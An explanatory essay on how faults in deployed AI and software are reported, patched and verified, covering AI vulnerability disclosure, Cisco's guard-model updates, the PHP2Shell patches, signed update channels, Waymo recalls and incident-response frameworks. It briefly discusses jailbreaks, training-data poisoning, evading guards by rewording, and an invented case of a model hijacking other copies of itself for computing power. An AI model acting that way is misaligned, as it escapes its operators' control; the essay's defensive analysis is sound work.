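The companies' reasons fit Lohn and Hoffman's forecast. Google wrote of jailbreaks that "fully mitigating may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI excluded some issues it could not fix directly. Others objected that the behaviour was normal for a language model, did no measurable harm, or could not be reproduced consistently. Eight companies offered a separate route for reports about AI, so an exclusion doesn't always mean that a company ignores the problem.

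*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) had already described a growing disconnect between established disclosure and AI security. But Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes to the rules between 2018 and August 2025, so some of the exclusions may be gone by now.

Lohn and Hoffman suggest telling users about a weakness even when the developer has no fix, because users can still protect themselves, for example by turning off face recognition on their phones. This is good advice when users have such an option, but when only the developer can protect them, publishing the details early mostly helps attackers.

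### One report, two teams

Suppose a researcher finds a small mark that makes a phone read a 30 sign as 80, and tells the maker. Security staff should receive the report, because they know how to keep it confidential, agree on a publication date and judge whether anyone is already using the attack. They also have practice in sorting good reports from bad ones. The security team for the programming language PHP published 15 vulnerabilities between July and mid-October 2026 and rejected more than 100 other reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that someone on the team reads each report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict.

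An attack on a model may work only some of the time, so testers may need many tries to reproduce it. If it works 10% of the time, a tester who tries it five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it work, and needs 29 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. An attacker can keep trying until it works. The team responsible for the model should therefore measure how often the attack works, then repeat the same test after the correction. If the attack uses a mark seen by a camera, the test should include different lighting and distances.

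Both teams then have to check for poisoning, which is tampering with the training data to create the weakness. Security staff can find out who was able to add photographs and when. Model staff can search for training photographs that contain the mark, and train a small model without the suspicious ones to see whether the weakness disappears. If the maker skipped this check and retrained on the same poisoned data, the attack would probably work on the new model too.

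| Task | Who leads | What happens without the other team |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | Security staff | Nobody recognises an unusual model failure as an attack |
| Reproduce it | Model staff | The details spread through ordinary bug lists before there is a fix |
| Check for poisoning | Both | A clean access log hides bad data, or clean-looking data hides a break-in |
| Build a stopgap | Security staff for rules, model staff for guard models | The rule blocks only the reported example |
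| Build the lasting fix | Model staff | The new model improves on average but has a variation of the same weakness |
| Approve the release | One named manager, with results from both teams | Each team assumes that the other has tested the fix |

Security staff who cannot test models are likely to close a valid report because the attack failed when they tried it. Model staff who do not handle reports may underrate a fault because they normally rank faults by frequency, and a mark that no driver has ever encountered appears to have a frequency of zero.

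Piao and colleagues recall a team that reported one weakness to several companies with commercial language systems. The team received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the weakness at the time. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Lohn and Dempsey recommend that researchers who study attacks on models work more closely with security practitioners. The case for joint teams is based more on examples like the unfixed weakness than on measured response times.

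### Rules first, guard models later

In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how Cisco updates a product that screens the inputs and outputs of other companies' language models. They assume that attackers will eventually get past any guard, so they concentrate on responding quickly.

Every night, a program collects new research papers, security blogs and similar sources. It gives each reported attack a priority score from 0 to 5:

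P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the models it affects, S the credibility of the source and E the ease of carrying out the attack. A language model drafts a report on each high-scoring attack, and an analyst corrects the draft and decides what to do.

The formula gives a lot of weight to the source. If T and M are both 4, an easy attack from an obscure source (S = 1, E = 5) scores 3.2, while a difficult one from a trusted source (S = 5, E = 1) scores 3.8. Cisco gives unreviewed research papers a low credibility score, although attackers can read them too.

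Cisco's quickest protection is a rule that looks for particular patterns of text. A person writes the rule, and a program runs it on every prompt in the company's database to see what else it would block. The effect of a rule is easy to predict because it changes the result only for prompts that match it. Cisco can reuse the guard models' saved scores for those prompts, so the test takes little compute. Cisco then runs the rule in a test environment and releases it to customers in stages.

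A rule works best on attacks that follow a template, and an attacker may evade it by rewording the prompt. A guard model can recognise new wordings, but it needs training examples. Cisco's staff therefore use a program to apply the new attack technique to many harmful requests, then train the guard on the results. Retraining can shift the guard's score for any prompt, including harmless ones that customers send every day, so a release takes several days to weeks.

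Accurate labels also take time. Suppose the guard is allowed to block at most 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts, but 1% of the test prompts labelled harmless are really attacks. A perfect guard would then appear to block 10 in 1,000 harmless prompts, and staff might reject it.

Cisco never changes a running guard. It installs the new version next to the old one and first runs it in shadow mode, where its decisions have no effect. Staff compare the two versions, write rules to correct any systematic mistakes, and then gradually move customers to the new version. If something goes wrong, they send requests back to the old version, which is still running, so the rollback needs no new installation.

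Shadow mode is a good test of how often a new guard would block harmless requests, but weaker evidence of how well the guard resists attack, because attackers cannot adapt to a guard that never blocks them. A rollback also reopens any hole the new guard had closed, so staff may have to keep the matching rule active on the old version.

Swanda and colleagues describe their own employer's product. Their design is sensible, but they give no response times, so readers cannot tell whether a typical rule takes an hour or a week to reach customers.

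### PHP: word gets out before the fix

In October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The flaws were conventional coding mistakes, but they were widely shared because about 70% of websites use PHP.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the problem in 2024 while fixing another one. The security team considered several solutions, but each would have broken existing programs, created a new way to crash servers or required changes to many other people's extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, and nobody had yet shown that an attack was possible. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay a "structural failure", and the team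 has begun moving towards majority decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report the main flaw |
| 25 September | Developers propose a fix |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on a decoy server |
| 18 October | Developers finish the fix |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
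| 21 October, from about 02:00 UTC | Amazon finds several attack programs |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the patches, a day earlier than planned |

The correction took 71 days from the August reports, including 45 days before anyone proposed a fix. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) writes that the fix changed 390 files because so much of the code relied on the same unsafe assumption. Some flaws in code are therefore almost as spread out as a weakness in a model's weights.

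Site owners waited about 23 hours for the patches after word of the attack got out. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif had published a video of its attack by mistake and copies circulated after the firm deleted it. The foundation said it couldn't release the fix at once because the packages were not ready.

Much of the advice that spread during the wait was wrong. The most popular suggestion was to switch off one setting, but Daubois says this helped only with the less prominent of the two flaws. None of the articles he read mentioned the stopgap that PHP's own advisory put first. A site owner who followed the popular advice could have felt safe while still exposed to the main attack. The developers could have published a short public notice about stopgaps within minutes of the leak if they had written it in advance.

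Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, had received the patch in advance like other distributors, but it published packages with the fix before the agreed time. The foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026) disputes this in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*.

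Amazon's records partly support Lorenc, because they suggest that somebody knew about the flaw four days before the patches. But Amazon said it was unclear whether the attempts it recorded on 21 October would have worked on real systems (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Chainguard protected its own customers a few hours sooner but increased the risk for a much larger group. An early release by PHP would have been easier to justify, since everyone could have installed it.

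On the day the patches came out, site owners had to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether it had been installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports that mass attacks began shortly after the release.

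Many servers could not install the patches. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (15%) with versions too old to receive updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

Even so, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says a wave of mass website hacks was "largely averted". Tsai's collection includes one confirmed attack on a decoy server and a campaign that took over 25 real servers, some in a system linked to the US government. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the episode was a real emergency or mass hysteria. The limited damage doesn't settle this. Many owners prevented some attacks by quickly patching their sites or taking them offline, but the main attack also seems to have been hard to carry out on a busy server.

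The fix for PHP2Shell was also incomplete. By 19 November, PHP had patched seven more critical flaws, and *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them came from that fix.

A leak like this would be less dangerous for a chatbot on its developer's own servers, because nobody else has to install the fix. But a leaked jailbreak would be easier to exploit, since anyone can paste the text into the chatbot, whereas turning the PHP attack into a working program took skill. If the developer has released the model's weights, it can't rely on secrecy or updates, because attackers can study the old model for as long as they like.

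### The update channel as a target

Attackers can also attack the system that delivers corrections. Anyone who controls it can send a faulty or malicious model to every copy at once, and the copies will install it because they are set up to accept updates from that system.

The simplest protection is to publish a fingerprint of each update, so that a device can detect any change to the file. Lohn and Hoffman note that this is normal practice for software. But an attacker who takes over the website hosting the file and fingerprint can replace both. Developers therefore sign updates with a secret key, and each device has a matching public key that can check the signature but cannot create one.

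Signing makes security depend on the key, because anyone who steals it can sign anything. The Update Framework (TUF), a widely used design, divides signing among four roles with separate keys.

| Role | What its key signs | What a thief could do with this key alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Replace all the other keys |
| Targets | The fingerprints of genuine files | Approve a malicious file, but not present it as current |
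| Snapshot | The versions of the lists that belong together | Very little without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp | A short-lived notice of the latest snapshot | Hide new updates from devices for a while |

The timestamp key has to be on a connected server because it signs a new notice every day or so. The developer can keep the root and targets keys offline and require several people to sign. If signing takes any three of five keys, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least three are stolen that year is about 1 in 100,000. This assumes the thefts are independent, which they would not be if all five keys were in the same safe.

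A file's signature remains valid after someone finds a flaw in the file. An attacker could therefore send a device last year's model, with a genuine signature and a known weakness. To prevent this, a device with TUF stores the version numbers of the lists it has received and rejects any list with a lower number. The lists also expire, so a device that stops receiving new ones can detect that someone may be blocking its updates.

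With this protection, the maker can still restore an older model by signing a new list that has a higher number and names the old file. The list should cover every file the model depends on, directly or indirectly. Otherwise an attacker could combine a new model with an old guard that has a known vulnerability, even though both files are genuine.

Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. It uses two sources of signed information. One is a list of all approved software, signed with keys that the maker keeps offline. The other is an online service, the director, which chooses the software for each car. The car's main computer installs an update only if the two agree. An attacker who broke into the director could withhold updates or choose an unsuitable one, but could not get the main computer to accept software that the maker had never approved.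 Some small computers check only the director's signature, so they have less protection.

Models that adapt to their owners are harder to check, because each one soon has a different fingerprint. Lohn and Hoffman warn that this makes it hard to tell which users are vulnerable and whether a patch has worked. A maker can reduce the problem by leaving the signed weights unchanged and storing the owner's corrections in a separate file.

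A signature shows who approved a file, not whether the file is safe. If someone has poisoned the training data, the developer will sign the poisoned model like any other. The people who hold the signing keys therefore need to see the results of the security and accuracy tests before they sign.

Requiring several signatures also slows the response to an attack, especially outside working hours. TUF lets a developer limit a key to signing certain files. On-call engineers could have a key that signs only guard rules, while new weights would still need signatures from three people. A thief with the rules key could then remove protections or block every request, but could not replace the model. Devices can limit that damage with a built-in minimum set of rules that rule updates cannot remove.

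## Showing that the fix worked

Once an update has reached every copy, the developer still has to find out whether the fault has stopped occurring in the field and whether the update broke anything that worked before. Tests before release provide some evidence on both questions, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. Cloudflare could confirm its repair of November 2025 within hours because its servers counted every failed request. A robotaxi that wrongly drives past a school bus produces no error message, so confirming a fix takes much longer.

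### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a folding sign on the side of the bus. Waymo's cars also had features to keep them from blocking buses and other vehicles with priority. Waymo's recall report traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' behaviour. After that change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on too early. The older features had not caused this before, so the case is a good example of what Sculley and colleagues call "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

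| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm folds |
| 25 September | A car receives the first of 12 citations |
| 17 October | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opens an evaluation |
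| 30 October | Waymo's field safety committee decides on a hotfix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |

The correction took 56 days from the first known event. Waymo spent 38 of those days reaching the decision, 6 on final checks and 12 on the rollout. Field monitoring detected the event of 22 September, but engineers identified the cause only in October, while investigating a rise in such events. The last of the 12 citations came on 14 November, during the rollout. None of the events caused a collision.

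The regulator acted after a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off, and down its other side. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, which comes to about 16 million miles in the 56 days.

### Violations after the update

Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that its updates were in place, although the rollout had only just begun. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district replied on 20 November, citing five more violations. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the cars obeyed the law, but Waymo refused.

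Some of those five violations may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, so they are weak evidence that the update failed. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three incidents after 17 November, when every car had the new software. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations since the school year began.

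At least one of the later violations happened in a different way. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The violation put the children in the same danger, but a perfect correction of the August fault would not have prevented it, because the car had waited as it should and then received a wrong answer.

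On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether Waymo's recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and is not a finding that the remedy failed. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the update, and the agency will also look for their causes.

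The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 8 weeks before the last car had the update and 25 in the next 25 school weeks. More than half of the incidents would then have come after the update, although the weekly rate had fallen by 60%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the real totals are confidential. Even so, if most incidents came after the update, it is hard to see how it could have fixed the problem completely, unless nearly all the later incidents had other causes.

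Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. The reply also suggests that the hotfix alone was not enough. If the violations stopped in March, ending them took at least 160 days from the first known event, about three times as long as installing the hotfix.

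### Comparisons with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall in December 2025, it said the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. That is a low standard. Only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January was a Waymo, and cameras on the district's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year.

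The district's figures allow a rough comparison with human drivers. The district counted 24 Waymo violations in about half a school year, and its cameras would have recorded roughly 3,500 violations by all vehicles in that time. Waymo's cars committed about 0.7% of the violations, so they did better than average only if they made up more than 0.7% of the traffic that met the buses. Their share of that traffic was probably smaller, since by June 2026 they had driven 21 million miles in Austin, about as far as 2,000 ordinary cars drive in a year. This suggests that they passed buses illegally at a higher rate than human drivers did over those months. But many of the violations happened before the update was complete, so the comparison does not disprove Waymo's claim about the updated cars.

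Waymo's figures to June 2026 cover about 271 million miles in five areas and show 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 55 fewer crashes, or about 3 instead of about 58. Quartz (2026) reports that the company's figures to March, which showed a 94% reduction, draw on peer-reviewed research. Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

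This is good evidence that the cars are much safer than human drivers overall, but weak evidence about how they behave around school buses. Crash figures don't count illegal passes in which nobody is hit, so they would look the same whether or not the fix had worked.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

A fix can also remove the reported cause but leave similar faults in place. Waymo's freeway recall of June 2026 followed incidents in April and May when its cars drove into construction zones. In its first report, filed on 17 June, the company promised only unspecified improvements. Its amended report of 2 July describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo had also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake.

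Rivers reports from the new recall documents that, after freeway driving resumed, Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were slowing traffic in a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the hard shoulder. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, citing repeated entries into active construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. As with the flooded-road recall, the restriction came before a lasting remedy. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on one and that nobody had been hurt.

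| Recall | Vehicles | Every car updated | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 17 November 2025 | More violations, and the recall query |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 29 June 2026 | 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Remedy unfinished | Waymo suspended freeway trips |
| Manual traffic control | 4,488 | 6 November 2026 | Too early to judge |

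The counts of 3,067 and 3,871 come from Waymo's filings. Rivers's figure of 4,488 covers the whole driverless fleet, including cars with a newer generation of the system. Press reports often round these numbers or apply one recall's count to another.

A rolling roadblock has no cones or construction signs, so better recognition of construction zones would not have helped there. The wider problem is that the cars do not reliably recognise a closed lane, whatever has closed it. But California's complaint was about construction zones, so the June update had probably not fully solved that problem either, unless a later release had undone part of the fix.

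Engineers can distinguish these explanations by replaying the sensor recordings from October and November through the June software. If the June software handles them correctly, a later release caused a regression. If it makes the same mistakes, the June fix never covered those cases. Replay becomes less reliable once the simulated car does something different from the real one, because the recorded traffic cannot react to it.

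### How many clean encounters it takes

The recall on manual traffic control followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished that update on 6 November, but its cars will rarely encounter the same situation, so even if the fix already works, it could take a long time to show that it does.

If a car fails in a share p of encounters, the chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A developer who has seen no failures in n encounters can therefore say with 95% confidence that

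p < 3/n

If a corrected system goes through n encounters without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 47,000 encounters.

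If a fleet met 200 stopped school buses a day, 30,000 encounters would take 150 school days, most of a school year. Four hours in a car park provide far fewer. Even if Waymo's two test cars had met a stopped bus 200 times that afternoon and made no mistakes, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%. If the uncorrected software failed once in 500 encounters, it would have had a 67% chance of passing the same test.

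Showing that a fix has done some good takes less evidence. Waymo received 12 citations in the 50 days to 14 November, or about one every four days. At that rate, 12 or 13 ordinary school days without a citation would have been good evidence of an improvement. Evidence that the fix was incomplete also came quickly, since Austin officials reported at least three incidents within 25 days of the last car's update.

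Fixes for rarer faults take longer to confirm. Two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix, for example, misjudged and hit a pickup that was being towed. Suppose the fleet meets a vehicle towed that way once a week and the old software fails in a tenth of these encounters. After installing the correction, Waymo would need 29 weeks without a failure to show from road data alone that the rate had fallen. In the meantime, it has to rely on simulations and staged tests, which can repeat the encounter thousands of times but may leave out whatever made the real one difficult.

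The rule applies only to failures that somebody would have noticed. If monitoring catches only one failure in five, 30,000 encounters with no detected failures show a failure rate below 1 in 2,000, not 1 in 10,000. The encounters also have to be independent, unlike 200 runs past the same seven buses in one car park.

A developer can save a lot of time by checking only the kind of input that the fix targets. The phone in earlier examples misreads 1 sign in 100,000, so a random sample would need 300,000 readings without an error to show an improvement. Suppose that 1 sign in 1,000 is electronic and the phone misreads 1% of those. Then 300 readings of electronic signs without an error are enough. The phones upload 200,000 photographs a day, about 200 of which would show electronic signs, so the maker could collect the evidence in two days. A filter that finds electronic signs would spare staff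 from checking the other photographs, provided it does not miss the signs that are hardest to read.

Every new release weakens the evidence already collected, because the clean encounters belong to an older version. If a company updates its cars every six weeks but needs 30 weeks of encounters to test a version, it never finishes testing any version on the road. The company has to show separately that each update leaves the earlier correction intact.

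### Cases that were right and are now wrong

The August release that caused the school-bus fault was itself an update, and it may well have improved Waymo's predictions on average. An average hides negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all tested cases that are negative flips.

Suppose a maker tests two versions of a sign reader on the same 1,000 photographs.

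| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but the negative flip rate is 2%. If the 20 negative flips are spread across many kinds of sign, few owners will notice. But if all 20 are signs with a painted 80, and the test contained only 25 of those, the new version reads at most 5 of the 25 correctly.

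People also learn when they can rely on a system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that updating to a more accurate model can make a person and the model perform worse together, because the person still trusts it in cases it now gets wrong. They measured compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right, which is 880 out of 900 in the example, or 97.8%. They also proposed penalizing new errors during training.

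Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) developed this idea for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They trained the new model partly to imitate the old one, with extra weight on examples the old model had classified correctly, so that the new model would copy fewer of the old mistakes. They reduced negative flips further by using a group of models as the reference instead of a single one, because separately trained models tend to make different mistakes on borderline cases and averaging their answers removes much of this variation.

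Another approach keeps the old model running. Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) trained a language classifier to mix the predictions of the old and new models, and reduced negative flips by 62% on average. But the developer has to run both models for every input, and if the old model has a dangerous fault, the mixture could bring some of it back.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied larger language models in *MUSCLE*. They trained adapters for the same tasks on successive versions of a model and found negative flips even when the training procedure was identical. An additional "compatibility adapter" removed up to 40% of these flips, for example in the change from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but most remained, and both models are now old. A company that builds on another developer's model should therefore expect some of its own working cases to break with each new version.

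A language model's answers can also flip between runs when nobody has changed the model, as Kübler and colleagues found, so a measured negative flip rate of 1% could be noise. A developer can check this by running the old version twice, counting the flips between those runs, and seeing how many more occur between the old version and the new one. Repeating each question several times also separates answers that have become reliably wrong from those that were always uncertain.

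Any update to a large model will probably cause some negative flips, so a developer who allowed none would rarely release anything. It is better to set limits according to the harm a flip could cause. The phone maker might accept a 2% rate for ordinary photo album labels but none in a permanent set of speed-sign tests. A robotaxi company could likewise allow none on recordings of stopped school buses, including every violation that led to an earlier correction. The rule of three still applies, so 300 such recordings without a failure show only that the failure rate on similar cases is below about 1%.

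## Who decides, and what the law requires

Waymo took about twice as long to decide on its school-bus hotfix as to check and install it, partly because engineers first had to find the cause. A decision can still easily take longer than the engineering, because stopping or changing a service has immediate drawbacks, while the harm it prevents is uncertain. Often, the engineer who notices a fault also needs approval from a manager who hasn't seen the evidence.

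Each extra approval required also makes it more likely that someone needed can't be reached. Suppose each of three managers has an 80% chance of answering the phone within 15 minutes. If all three must agree to stop the service, the company has a 51% chance of being able to act in that time. If any one of them can decide alone, the chance is 99%. Restarting is less urgent, so it makes sense to let one person stop a service but require several to restart it.

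### Roles, thresholds and drills

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) is an industry standard announced on 18 November 2025 (OASIS Open, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks*, 2025). In its example division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry out the decision, legal staff advise, and communications staff are informed. The example leaves open whether the commander may go ahead if no lawyer can be reached at night. A company that adopts these roles should settle this in writing.

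The commander also has to be available when an incident happens. Companies usually keep a rota of on-call staff who must respond within a set time, and a second person takes over if the first doesn't answer. Whoever is on duty should have the authority to stop the service, and the passwords and tools to do it, which some Cloudflare staff lacked during the November 2025 outage.

If a threshold is set in advance, the person on duty doesn't have to argue about whether a problem is serious enough to act on. The threshold should specify a measurement, a level, an action and the person who takes it. For example, the maker of the sign-reading phone could decide that after three confirmed misreadings in one day, the on-call engineer switches off the sign reader within an hour, without a meeting.

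The level of the threshold matters. If the maker checks every uploaded photograph, it finds an average of two wrong readings a day. A threshold of three has a 32% chance of being reached on any given day and a 93% chance of being reached within a week. A threshold of one has an 86% chance of being reached on the first day, but a single checking mistake could then switch off a million sign readers.

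Drills show whether these arrangements work. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussing an invented incident every quarter, and also practising technical tasks and timing them. The technical practice is needed because a discussion can reveal that two managers each think the other decides, but not that the off switch has stopped working. If 12 people share the on-call rota and each quarterly drill tests the one person on duty, testing all of them takes at least three years, so a company with a large rota needs more frequent drills.

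Governments have begun to prepare in similar ways. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used two such discussions, hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI, to refine a playbook for AI security incidents. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published a framework that extends existing incident response to AI and includes a checklist for an organisation's chief AI officer.

### The deployment corrections framework

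*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is the most detailed proposal for withdrawing or restricting a live model. It is meant for the most capable models and for catastrophic risks, such as help with designing a pathogen, but much of it applies to ordinary faults. It describes five kinds of correction: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down.

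*Preparation* comes first. The developer works out how the model could cause serious harm, sets thresholds, and writes a response plan that names who makes each decision. Customers who depend on the model for safety agree on a fallback, which might be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. The plan must also specify which corrections happen automatically. For example, a filter should block a dangerous recipe without waiting for human review, because the user would already have the recipe by the time a person reviewed it.

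O'Brien and colleagues leave open how a company should divide authority, but they point to the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to request a halt. Similarly, Amazon's customer support staff can withdraw a product from sale after reports of defects. Sharing this power widely leads to more false alarms. If 50 engineers can stop a service and each does so wrongly once in ten years, the service stops needlessly five times a year on average.

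*Monitoring* continues as long as the model is live. The developer repeats its tests on updated versions, watches inputs and outputs, and collects reports from users, researchers and the press. Staff sort alerts into real incidents, harmless events such as planned security tests, and false alarms. They pass serious cases to someone who can act. People start to ignore alerts when too many are false, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for a shutdown.

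*Execution* begins when staff confirm a serious incident. They assess its severity, alert the relevant authorities, contain the harm, and then remove the cause. Customers who depend on the model for safety switch to their fallbacks.

One of the paper's invented cases shows how these stages fit together. Soon after 1 a.m., a model starts hijacking requests to other copies of itself to get more computing power. About 15% of answers are irrelevant, rising to 30% over the next hour. An automatic limit then cuts off all but a few essential customers because users have marked 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that someone hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader follows the playbook and shuts the model down.

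The case supports giving the night shift real authority, but its automatic limit is weaker than it looks. Only a tenth of the bad answers reach a person who can mark them, and the rest go to automated programs. If the limit counts marks as a share of all answers, it can't trigger until 30% of answers are bad, even if users mark every bad answer they see.

*Recovery* includes repairing the model, testing it with outside help, telling customers, and reviewing why earlier checks missed the fault. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an extremely high bar for restoring a model found to be capable of causing a catastrophe. They also recommend exceptions in service contracts, since a company that has promised 99.9% availability could feel pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon.

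Correcting a live model requires control over access to it. A developer can't restrict the use of released or stolen weights, and may struggle to do so if a partner company has its own copy. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep control of access, require partners to comply with corrections, and look for other ways to give researchers the benefits of open release. They also suggest involving cloud companies, which could shut down harmful copies running on their machines.

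This is a good argument for treating the release of weights as irreversible. It doesn't show that a developer should never release them, because it leaves out people who could repair or study the model themselves. Whether to release the weights depends on how much harm the model could do.

Shutting a model down can also cause harm. Customers' products may stop working, and in some industries people could die. The developer may lose money and reputation, and its customers may move to a less careful competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more as their models become part of other systems. They suggest fallbacks, refunds and perhaps a shared insurance fund like the ones shipowners have. These proposals are sensible,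 but O'Brien and colleagues do not test whether they make companies act sooner.

### What developers have promised

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 2.2, from May 2025, was more specific about live models. If a model needed stronger safeguards and no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic promised to "de-deploy the model and replace it" with a less capable one. It also promised to run exercises for incidents such as severe jailbreaks.

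Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026) has no clause on withdrawing a live model and does not require drills, although other company documents may cover these. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on deployment plans. The company promises to delay deployment in certain situations, for instance if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. In other situations it "would strongly consider pausing". It also notes that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

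Anthropic's reason for the change is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This is a serious argument against long pauses in development, but it has less force against withdrawing one faulty model for a week while an older one takes its place.

OpenAI's commitments also focus on the decision to release. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company does not deploy a model with dangerous capabilities above a certain level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal group of leaders recommends the safeguards. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). A month later it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News'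 *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026)).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a separate incident response plan for live models. Staff assess how severe an incident is, contain it if needed, find the cause and report to the authorities where the law requires it. The description sets no level of harm at which OpenAI must withdraw a model. The framework also sets a very high threshold for severe harm, giving as examples more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The flattering GPT-4o update would have been far below that threshold, although the incident plan covers a wider range of events.

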